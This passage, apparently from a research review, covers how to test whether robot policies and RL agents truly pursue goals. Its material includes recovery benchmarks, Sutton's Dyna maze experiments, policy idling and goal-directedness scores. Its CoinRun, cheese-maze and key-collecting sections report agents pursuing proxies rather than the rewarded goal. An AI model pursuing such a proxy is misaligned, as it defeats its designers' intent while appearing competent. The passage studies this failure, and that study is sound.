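
The two recovery rates don't measure how often the policy recovers from a typical mistake, because the scenarios aren't a random sample of mistakes. Many come from failed runs, and the annotators threw out any deviation that the policy went on to correct. For the 200-scenario LIBERO test set, Li and colleagues also added 127 scenarios made by introducing random errors into the robot's movements and 31 that people steered the robot into by hand. They then ran four policies five times each from every candidate state and kept only the states from which between 2 and 18 of the 20 attempts succeeded.

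Suppose a robot goes off course 100 times in ordinary use. It easily corrects 70 of these deviations, cannot recover from 10, and recovers from half of the remaining 20. Its overall recovery rate is 80 per cent, but on a benchmark that kept only those 20 it would score 50 per cent. The fall from 98.83 to 48.00 per cent therefore reflects both the difficulty of recovering and how Li and colleagues chose the scenarios. The comparison between the two policies is more reliable because both faced the same states.

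On a second set of tasks, RoboTwin, policies recovered from their own mistakes in only 15 to 20 per cent of attempts, while the best alternative policy recovered from the same mistakes in 58 to 70 per cent. Part of this gap is also due to how the states were selected. A state that came from one policy's failure stays in the benchmark only if some of the 20 attempts succeed, and if that policy keeps failing, the successes must come from the others. Still, the result shows that most of these states were recoverable.

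The handover also limits what the test can show about replay. Each policy starts with an empty history and no queued actions, so it has no earlier plan to continue. This makes it more a test of plasticity than of persistence.

### Four levels of recovery

In *LIBERO-Recover*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) took 2,178 scenarios from failures by six policies and sorted them by what the robot would have to do next. A vision-language model helped find the moment of failure in each video and classify it. The ranges below cover six policies on four groups of tasks.

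| Level | What recovery requires | Success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Try the same action again, with the object where it was | 7.4–56.9 |
| 2 | Adapt the action to an object that has shifted a little | 3.6–41.9 |
| 3 | First restore the object, such as a bowl knocked out of place | 4.2–35.2 |
| 4 | First clear away something else that now blocks the task | 0–12.4 |

(π0 and OpenVLA-OFT have identical results at every level on one group of tasks, and several more matching figures elsewhere, which may be a copying error.)

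At the fourth level, as with the board between the block and the bin, approaching the target more accurately doesn't help, and the robot has to do something the instruction doesn't mention. The policies' near-total failure here suggests that they have few other ways to reach the goal, even when they can correct an ordinary error.

The low success at the first level is more surprising, since the object hasn't moved. Selection probably explains some of it, because each scenario begins where a policy has just failed, often in a position from which it grasps badly. Unlike Li and colleagues, Liu and colleagues also didn't use repeated trials to remove the hardest states, which may partly explain their lower success rates.

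In one study, recovery became less common as the number of actions in a chunk rose from 4 to 32, which fits the idea that a robot needs to look again after a mistake. But in LIBERO-MAX, looking more often did not reliably help. X-VLA succeeded in 10.8 per cent of disturbed runs when it looked after every 2 actions and in 39.2 per cent when it looked after every 16. These findings conflict less than they seem to, because X-VLA worked much better overall with longer chunks. The gap between its undisturbed and disturbed runs also grew with the longer interval, so disturbances did more harm when it looked less often.

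Liu and colleagues added human demonstrations of recovery to the usual training data for the policy GR00T N1.5, which helped only a little. Its average recovery rate rose from 17.8 to 21.2 per cent, and its success rate on ordinary LIBERO tasks rose from 86.5 to 87.2 per cent.

### Missing skill or missing goal?

A robot that fails to pick up a moved block may have aimed correctly but fumbled the grasp. In that case, the failure is evidence of poor skill but only weak evidence about whether the robot was pursuing the block. A success rate can't distinguish a fumbled grasp from a robot repeating a learned motion without adjusting to the block's new position, so the tester has to look at how the robot failed.

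Uneven recovery within a task often suggests differences in skill. Li and colleagues found that one policy, LingBot-VA, recovered in 86 per cent of scenarios that required it to approach an object again from a bad position, but in only 22 per cent of those that required it to correct a bad position while placing the object. The instruction was the same before and after each deviation, so the simplest explanation is that the policy is worse at placing.

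Retrying after a missed grasp is evidence that a policy is not just replaying a fixed sequence of movements. Liu and colleagues observed that policies tended to repeat the failed action, sometimes making the situation worse, so something about the missed grasp must have affected what the policy did next. The policy need not have recognised the failure, however. A policy without memory produces the same action whenever the scene looks the same, so it will keep trying while the object stays put. It persists with little variation, as Russell's sparrows did with their nest in the gutter.

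A policy's success is harder to interpret when the scene is put right first. Li and colleagues restarted π0.5 from 30 steps before the point where each run had gone off course, and its recovery rate rose from 64.4 to 74.0 per cent. The method in *Imagining Recovery* moves the arm and any important displaced objects back into a familiar arrangement before returning control to the policy. This raised π0.5's average success from 43.5 to 88.2 per cent, or to 81.9 per cent after allowing for how often the arm could do the rearranging itself. The policy could clearly finish from familiar states, but the improvement doesn't show that it was tracking the object, because a replay of recorded movements would benefit from the same help.

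A better control is to start the run with the object already in its new position. If the policy fails there too, it may be unable to grasp the object in that position, and its failure when the object is moved mid-run is no evidence that it overlooked the move. If it succeeds there but reaches for the old position when the object is moved mid-run, it can grasp the object in the new position but did not correct its course. The Pre runs in CALVIN-MAX allow this comparison case by case, although equal average losses in the Pre and Mid runs could include cases of both kinds. A tester could count only the moved blocks that a policy picks up in its Pre run and measure how often it reaches for the old position in the matching Mid run.

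## Do trained agents pursue the goal or something that usually leads to it?

Pushing a robot or moving its target usually leaves a direct route open, so the robot can recover by always moving closer to the target. Two other perturbations are harder. The tester can block the usual route, so that the agent must first move away from the goal, or separate the goal from something that accompanied it throughout training, such as one corner of a maze. The first tests whether the agent can reach the goal another way, and the second tests whether it was pursuing the goal or the thing that accompanied it. Trained agents manage some detours, but when researchers move the goal, many agents navigate skilfully to where it used to be.

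### Why going downhill isn't enough

Some robots stop short of a goal even though, unlike a marble stopped by a small ridge, they have the energy to continue. A potential-field planner steers a robot as though the goal pulled on it and obstacles pushed it away. Suppose the pull is 1 newton for every metre between robot and goal, and a long wall pushes straight outward with 5/s² newtons, where s is the robot's distance from the wall in metres. The goal is 4 metres behind the face of the wall, and the robot approaches head-on. One metre from the wall, the pull and the push are both 5 newtons, so the robot stops.

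If a tester shoves this robot half a metre closer to the wall, the force pushing it away from the wall grows to 20 newtons and drives it back. If the tester shoves it a metre sideways, the goal's pull has a sideways component of 1 newton, which also brings it back. The robot therefore passes a push test, even though it settles in front of a wall rather than at the goal.

*Your Vision-Language-Action Model Already Has Attention Heads For Path Deviation Detection* (2026) compares a potential-field planner with a learned policy in a simulated area containing 80 cylinders and 60 walls. The planner reached its target in 57.4 per cent of runs and crashed in 7.8 per cent. Nearly all the other runs presumably timed out, though a robot can run out of time without being trapped. The learned policy reached its target in 87.3 per cent of runs and rarely timed out, but it crashed slightly more often (10.6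 per cent).

The potential-field robot gets stuck because of the shape of its field, and a differently shaped field would lead it downhill all the way to the goal. Suppose each square of a grid held the number of steps to the goal along the shortest open route. An agent that always moved to a lower number would get around every wall without planning ahead, even where it had to move away from the goal at first. A detour around a familiar wall is therefore weak evidence of planning, and the tester learns more by adding a wall after the agent has learned its numbers.

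### Sutton's blocked path

Q-learning, a standard reinforcement-learning method, builds a landscape of this kind from experience. The agent stores a value Q(x, a) for each move a in each square x. After a move that earns reward r and leads to square y, it updates the value:

Q(x, a) ← Q(x, a) + β·(r + γ·e(y) − Q(x, a))

Here e(y) is the highest value stored for any move from y, β sets how fast the agent learns, and γ is a number below 1 that makes distant rewards count for less. If γ is 0.9 and reaching the goal earns a reward of 1, the forward moves along a corridor have values of 1, 0.9, 0.81, 0.729 and so on, counting back from the goal.

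Suppose the agent is two steps from the goal when a tester blocks the way forward. Moving forward has a value of 0.9 and moving backward 0.729. When the agent bumps into the block, it gets no reward and stays where it is, so with β at 0.5 the forward value falls only to 0.855. It takes five bumps for that value to drop below 0.729. The agent then steps back, but forward still has the highest value from there, so it returns to the block. It keeps moving back and forth in front of the block until the values along the whole corridor fall below those of some other route.

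An agent with a model of the maze can record that a path is blocked after bumping into the obstacle once, then work out the consequences without making more moves. Sutton's *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming* describes a family of systems, called Dyna, that combine learning from real moves with planning in a model. After each real move, a Dyna system takes several imagined moves in its learned model and learns from them as if they were real. In a fixed maze of 6 by 9 squares, a version with no imagined moves had learned only the last step of the route by the middle of its second trip. A version with 100 imagined moves per real move generally followed the best path by its fourth trip.

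Sutton then changed the maze while the systems were running. In the blocking experiment, they had 1,000 time steps to learn a short path before he closed it and opened a longer one elsewhere. Two versions that stored action values, Dyna-Q and Dyna-Q+, reliably found the new path after about 800 steps. A third, Dyna-AHC, kept its action preferences in a separate table and earned almost nothing after the change. All three took ten imagined moves per real one, so having a model was not enough by itself. (It also means that the experiment does not measure how much planning helped with the detour.)

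The planners took eight hundred steps because the new opening was not in their models and they had to find it by wandering. An agent that already knew both routes could switch as soon as it discovered the block, so a tester should record whether the agent has had a chance to learn the other route.

The shortcut experiment makes the same point from the other direction. After 3,000 steps Sutton opened a shorter path and left the old one in place. Only Dyna-Q+ found it. The other systems could still reach the goal, and nothing happened to contradict their models. Dyna-Q+ adds a bonus to any move it hasn't tried for a while, replacing r in the update with

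r + ε·√n

where n is the number of time steps since it last tried the move and ε is a small constant. A move untried for 2,500 steps gets five times the bonus of one untried for 100. The bonus had a small cost before the shortcut opened, because Dyna-Q+ kept checking moves that led nowhere useful. An agent that misses a shortcut may therefore be pursuing the goal perfectly well and just not exploring.

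### Detours by trained agents

Many policies stop learning when training ends, so they can't lower their stored values as Dyna-Q does. They take a detour only if the rule they learned produces one, or if they keep some memory of the current run.

*MemTransfer* (2026) tests agents that navigate with records of earlier trips. The agents had four demonstrations per task, and then the researchers blocked part of the route. The old records still helped overall, but when an agent tried to enter a blocked cell, it went on to complete the task only about 30 per cent of the time, whether it used episodic memory or kept the full history in view. The episodic-memory agents succeeded more often overall on blocked routes, but that isn't evidence of better recovery, since an agent can also succeed by never running into the block.

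*RL-Ballast* (2026) trained an agent to move ballast water between a ship's tanks, then blocked a valve or pipe without telling the agent which. The agent could detect the blockage only from tank levels that failed to change. It succeeded in all 1,000 trials for each of six blockages, after an average of 2.5 failed actions. This is good evidence of plasticity, but a simple rule of eliminating each failed option and trying the next might do as well.

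The newest of these experiments deals directly with goals on the far side of a wall. Swaminathan, Gondha and colleagues (2026), in *Direction-Conditioned Policies for Online Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, start from the problem that defeats the potential-field robot: the straight line to the goal may point through a wall. Their system learns an encoder ψ, which turns each position into a list of numbers. Training places positions close together in this learned space if the agent tends to get from one to the other. The policy then receives the displacement

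v = ψ(goal) − ψ(current position)

as a direction and a length. If the encoder has learned the maze well, following v can mean walking away from the goal.

The encoder learned this only partly. In a U-shaped maze, the straight line conflicted with the shortest route for 2,336 pairs of positions. Moving to reduce the learned distance gave a correct first step for 70.9 per cent of these pairs, compared with 64.7 per cent for an encoder trained by the standard method. A simulated four-legged robot reached its goal in 55.0 per cent of U-maze runs with the direction input and 40.8 per cent without it, although the margins of error overlap. A simulated humanoid reached it in 8.4 per cent of runs with the input and never without it.

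### Reversing the direction signal

Swaminathan and colleagues also tested whether trained policies for a wheeled robot in a U-maze used the direction signal they received. Reversing only that signal cut success from 45.8 per cent to 0.2 per cent. The test covered three policies, 42 combinations of start and goal, and four initial headings. If each combination ran once, successes fell from about 231 in 504 runs to one. In a second task, pushing a puck, reversal cut success from 35.9 to 2.9 per cent. The robot still touched the puck often but rarely moved it to the right place.

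This is a false-reading test applied inside the policy instead of at a sensor. The result is strong evidence that the signal steers the robot, but weaker evidence that the robot was pursuing whatever the signal pointed to. Success fell substantially when the researchers set the direction to zero, but a nonsensical value in an important input could have that effect anyway. Success at the original goal also fell when they supplied the direction of a different goal, which is a more natural input. The most convincing result would be a robot that reliably arrived at the other goal.

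### Robots that stop short

Learned manipulation policies can also get stuck partway through a task with nothing in the way. Chen, Brakel and colleagues (2025), in *Exploiting Policy Idling for Dexterous Manipulation*, studied robots that idle, or almost stop moving, just before a difficult step such as grasping a glass. Idling occurred in 84.9 per cent of failed runs across nine simulated two-armed tasks, and in 90 per cent of failed runs when a real three-fingered hand plugged in a connector.

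One cause of idling is the training data. People who demonstrate a task tend to pause before a delicate movement, and a policy that copies them pauses too. A policy without memory can then get stuck repeating the same tiny movement, because the scene hasn't changed. Chen and colleagues found that the variance of the policy's actions was about six times lower in idle states than elsewhere, which fits this explanation better than wavering between options. But the connector policy had learned from demonstrations without pauses, and it probably idled because the real world looked different from its simulator.

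The remedy is to shake the robot. When software detects idling, it briefly overrides the policy and commands the joint positions

σ·(current positions) + (1 − σ)·(starting positions)

With σ at 0.6, this moves the arms 40 per cent of the way back toward their starting pose, and the policy continues from there. Without further training, this raised success in the simulated tasks by an average of 4.4 percentage points, and it worked better than adding random noise to the actions. On the real task, the software lifted the arm by 5 centimetres, and the rate of complete insertions rose by 15 to 35 percentage points, or three to seven more successes in 20 trials.

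Chen and colleagues describe idle states as basins of attraction and conclude that idling causes the failures. The small average gain from perturbing idle robots in simulation suggests that it often doesn't. A robot that has knocked its target out of reach may idle because the task has already gone wrong, and perturbing it will not help. Where perturbation does help, the policy evidently had the skill to finish and was stuck. This doesn't mean that finishing the task is its goal, since tapping a bowl can free a marble from a dent and let it roll to the bottom, even though the marble has no goal.

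### Moving the coin

An agent can also fail without getting stuck, by going to the wrong place. The standard example uses CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and must avoid enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on many different levels, always with the coin against a wall at the far right, and rewarded them only for touching the coin. When the researchers then put the coin in random places, the agents still dodged obstacles competently but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

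Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation. In an unfamiliar setting, the agent keeps its skills but uses them to pursue something other than what its reward specified. They contrast it with a capability failure, in which the agent dies or gets stuck. A robot arm that reaches for a block's old position may only be repeating a movement, though the behaviour looks similar. The CoinRun agents found their way through levels they had never seen, so they can't have been repeating a memorised sequence of movements.

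Success rates can hide the failure, because the coin often lies on the agent's way to the end of the level. In a later study, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained in the same way collected the moved coin in 59.13 per cent of levels, but a baseline agent collected it in 55.50 per cent. Correcting for chance, as the persistence measure P does, gives (0.5913 − 0.5550) / (1 − 0.5550), or about 0.08. Even that small excess may only reflect skill at avoiding monsters and lava. The researchers watched the agent run past coins without turning back.

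Other researchers reproduced this result in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022). The agent also ignored the moved coin in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024), which tests whether agents can avoid such errors by asking an expert for help.

### Which end state was it heading for?

The agents may not have been trying to reach the end of the level. They might have been heading for the wall that stood beside the coin in training, or just moving right. To find out which, Langosco and colleagues let the agent pass through the end wall. Each of the 114 times it reached the wall, it went through and kept going, whereas an agent seeking the wall should have stopped or come back.

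The agent's network has two parts, a "critic" that estimates how much reward will follow from each situation and an "actor" that chooses the moves. The critic's estimates peaked just before the agent passed through the wall and did not discernibly depend on whether a coin was visible. These estimates did not match what the actor did, so someone who inferred the agent's goal from them would have predicted the wrong behaviour.

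The researchers also trained an agent in mazes where a piece of cheese was always in the top right corner. When they moved the cheese, the agent still went to the corner. In another game, an agent earned reward by opening chests, each of which used up one key, and in training there were twice as many chests as keys. When there were instead twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although it could use only half of them. Collecting keys had been a good way to earn reward only while keys were scarce.

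Sometimes the training doesn't determine which of two objects an agent should pursue. One agent learned to find a yellow line placed at random in a maze, and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem in 89 per cent of 102 runs. Brown and Young (2026) tested such choices systematically in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*. They trained 108 agents to reach objects such as a red cross, some on one object and others on two in succession. Each agent then faced all 276 possible pairs of 24 objects, with 100 runs per pair.

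To check whether the choices were consistent, Brown and Young gave each object a score and predicted that an agent would choose A over B with probability

1 / (1 + exp(score of B − score of A))

If three objects score 2, 1 and 0, the agent should choose the first over the second 73 per cent of the time and the first over the third 88 per cent of the time. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the more frequently chosen object in 89.73 per cent of the remaining pairs. Training did not require this consistency, because each agent had earned reward from only one kind of object at a time.

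In these mazes, shape usually mattered more than colour, the opposite of what Langosco and colleagues found with the gem. The two experiments used different objects, and Brown and Young found that some shapes and colours had far more influence than others, so neither result is likely to hold generally. Agents also kept preferences from the first stage of training after the second, even for features that the second object lacked. An agent's latest training goal therefore doesn't reliably predict what it will head for in a new environment.

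### How much variety does the training need?

Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in 2 per cent of CoinRun training levels greatly reduced the failures. A commenter on *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures*, a blog post by jbkjr and Langosco (2021) about the same experiment, read their graph as a threefold reduction and noticed that agents trained with more random coins died or got stuck more often. *Goal Misgeneralization* reports that agents trained with coins spread over the last fifth of the level learned to find them anywhere in it.

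The agent needed more variation in the cheese maze, where it kept using the corner as a guide until the cheese could appear anywhere in quite a large region.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) explains why a few varied levels may not be enough. Suppose the coin is in an unusual place in one level out of a hundred. An agent that ignores it there loses at most about 1 per cent of its average reward, so training for a high average puts little pressure on the agent to change. The paper favours training on the levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible result. In its experiments with simulated grids, this made agents more likely to learn the intended goal, though not in every case.

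### Scoring behaviour against a goal

All these judgments about what an agent was heading for depend on how well a goal predicts its movements. Langosco and colleagues made this explicit in a small grid by comparing two explanations of each path: that the agent was trying to reach a particular square, and that it was following an arbitrary rule. Their method assigned a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed both to an agent that reliably navigated to the goal's old position and to one that found the goal wherever it was. It assigned 0.07 to an agent that had memorised one path and moved at random elsewhere. The method therefore correctly counts recovery toward the wrong place as goal-directed.

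*Measuring Goal-Directedness* develops the idea into a continuous score, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). The tester first chooses a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome, and considers agents that pursue it with varying degrees of competence. In a single decision, such an agent chooses each action with a probability proportional to

exp(β × expected utility of the action)

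If β is 0, it acts at random, and as β grows, it chooses the best action more reliably. Among all behaviours that achieve a given average utility, this is the most random, so it assumes nothing about the agent beyond how well it does. Over a series of decisions, the expected utility also allows for the choices still to come. The score is then

MEG = max over β of the average of Σ [log p_β(action taken) − log(1/n)]

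where p_β is the probability that this model gives to the action, n is the number of actions available, and the sum runs over all decisions. The score measures how much better the goal predicts the behaviour than pure chance does.

Take a mouse that must go left or right, with cheese on one side. If it goes toward the cheese 80 per cent of the time, the best-fitting model does so too, and the average log probability is 0.8·log 0.8 + 0.2·log 0.2 = −0.50. Chance gives log ½ = −0.69, so the mouse scores 0.19. A mouse that always finds the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two actions. (So does a mouse that always avoids it, since β can be negative.)

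Applying the formula to a CoinRun-like case shows why the tester has to move the goal:

| Behaviour | Candidate goal | Cheese always on the right | Cheese on either side equally often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes to the cheese | Get the cheese | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Goes to the cheese | Reach the right-hand end | 0.69 | 0 |
| Always goes right | Get the cheese | 0.69 | 0 |
| Always goes right | Reach the right-hand end | 0.69 | 0.69 |

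While the cheese stays on the right, both goals fit both mice perfectly, and no amount of further data would help.

### Narrower goals and nearer goals

The gridworld experiments in *Measuring Goal-Directedness* show that several goals can fit one behaviour even without such a coincidence. An agent crosses a grid of 4 by 10 squares toward a goal in one corner, while wind sometimes blows it toward a cliff. The researchers enlarged the goal from one square to as many as four. For each size, they gave the best possible policy two scores, one using the true reward and one using the best-fitting reward that a neural network could find.

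| Goal squares | MEG for the true reward | MEG for the best reward found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

When the goal covers more squares, more policies do well, so doing well is weaker evidence that the agent is aiming for it. The slight rise at four squares is an exception. The second column stays high because the agent always heads for the nearest goal squares, and a goal made up of only those squares predicts its path better than the real goal does. In the first row, the network found a reward that fits worse than the true one, which can happen because its search isn't guaranteed to find the best fit.

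Small errors can affect a policy's score more than the size of the goal does. When the researchers made a policy act at random 10 per cent of the time, it scored 2.4 for the true reward but 26.1 for the best reward found. This is probably because agents in the model make a mistake less often when it loses them more reward, whereas this policy made large and small mistakes equally often. So the reward that best describes an imperfect agent's behaviour may not be the one it was trained on.

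Behaviour also doesn't show whether an agent is pursuing an outcome or the last step toward it. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* proves that if an agent can affect an outcome only through some intermediate state, its goal-directedness score is at least as high for that state as for the outcome. For example, if a robot arm can get a block into a bin only by releasing it at a certain point, it will score at least as high for releasing the block there as for getting it into the bin. A tester could move the bin to find out which the arm is pursuing, just as moving the coin showed whether the agent was pursuing the coin or the end of the level.

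Any policy that never acts at random gets the maximum score for the goal of performing the actions it performs. An arm replaying a stored motion would be perfectly goal-directed by this measure, so the tester has to exclude actions from the candidate goals and consider only results, such as where the block ends up.

Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, measure goal-directedness without assuming a particular goal. They estimate how much more likely a policy is to have come from optimising a randomly chosen reward than from choosing actions at random. In 10,000 small random environments, the most useful clue was whether the policy chose actions that left it where it was, which optimised policies did less often. By that standard an idling robot looks undirected, but so might one that stays still because it has reached its goal.

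### Can a marble have a score?

MEG requires a decision variable with more than one possible value. The highest possible score is the sum of log n over all decisions, where n is the number of values a decision can take. A marble at a given position and speed can move in only one way under the laws of mechanics, so n is 1, log n is 0, and the marble scores 0 for every goal.

This seems to exclude the marble, but only because the tester decided beforehand that it had no choices. Another tester could treat "left" and "right" as its two options. If the marble starts in thick honey, equally often on either side of the bowl, it always moves toward the bottom and scores 0.69, the same as the perfect mouse. That score correctly reflects that "it heads for the bottom" predicts the motion, but the formula doesn't show whether the motion was an action. Describing the mouse in physical detail wouldn't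 give a better answer, because if the laws governing its brain also allow only one movement at each moment, it scores 0 too.

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* discusses an earlier proposal that might do better, which counts something as an agent if it would act differently when its actions had different consequences. A marble released from the rim of a bowl starts rolling the same way whether or not there is a ridge lower down, while a robot that could see the ridge and plan around it would set off in another direction.
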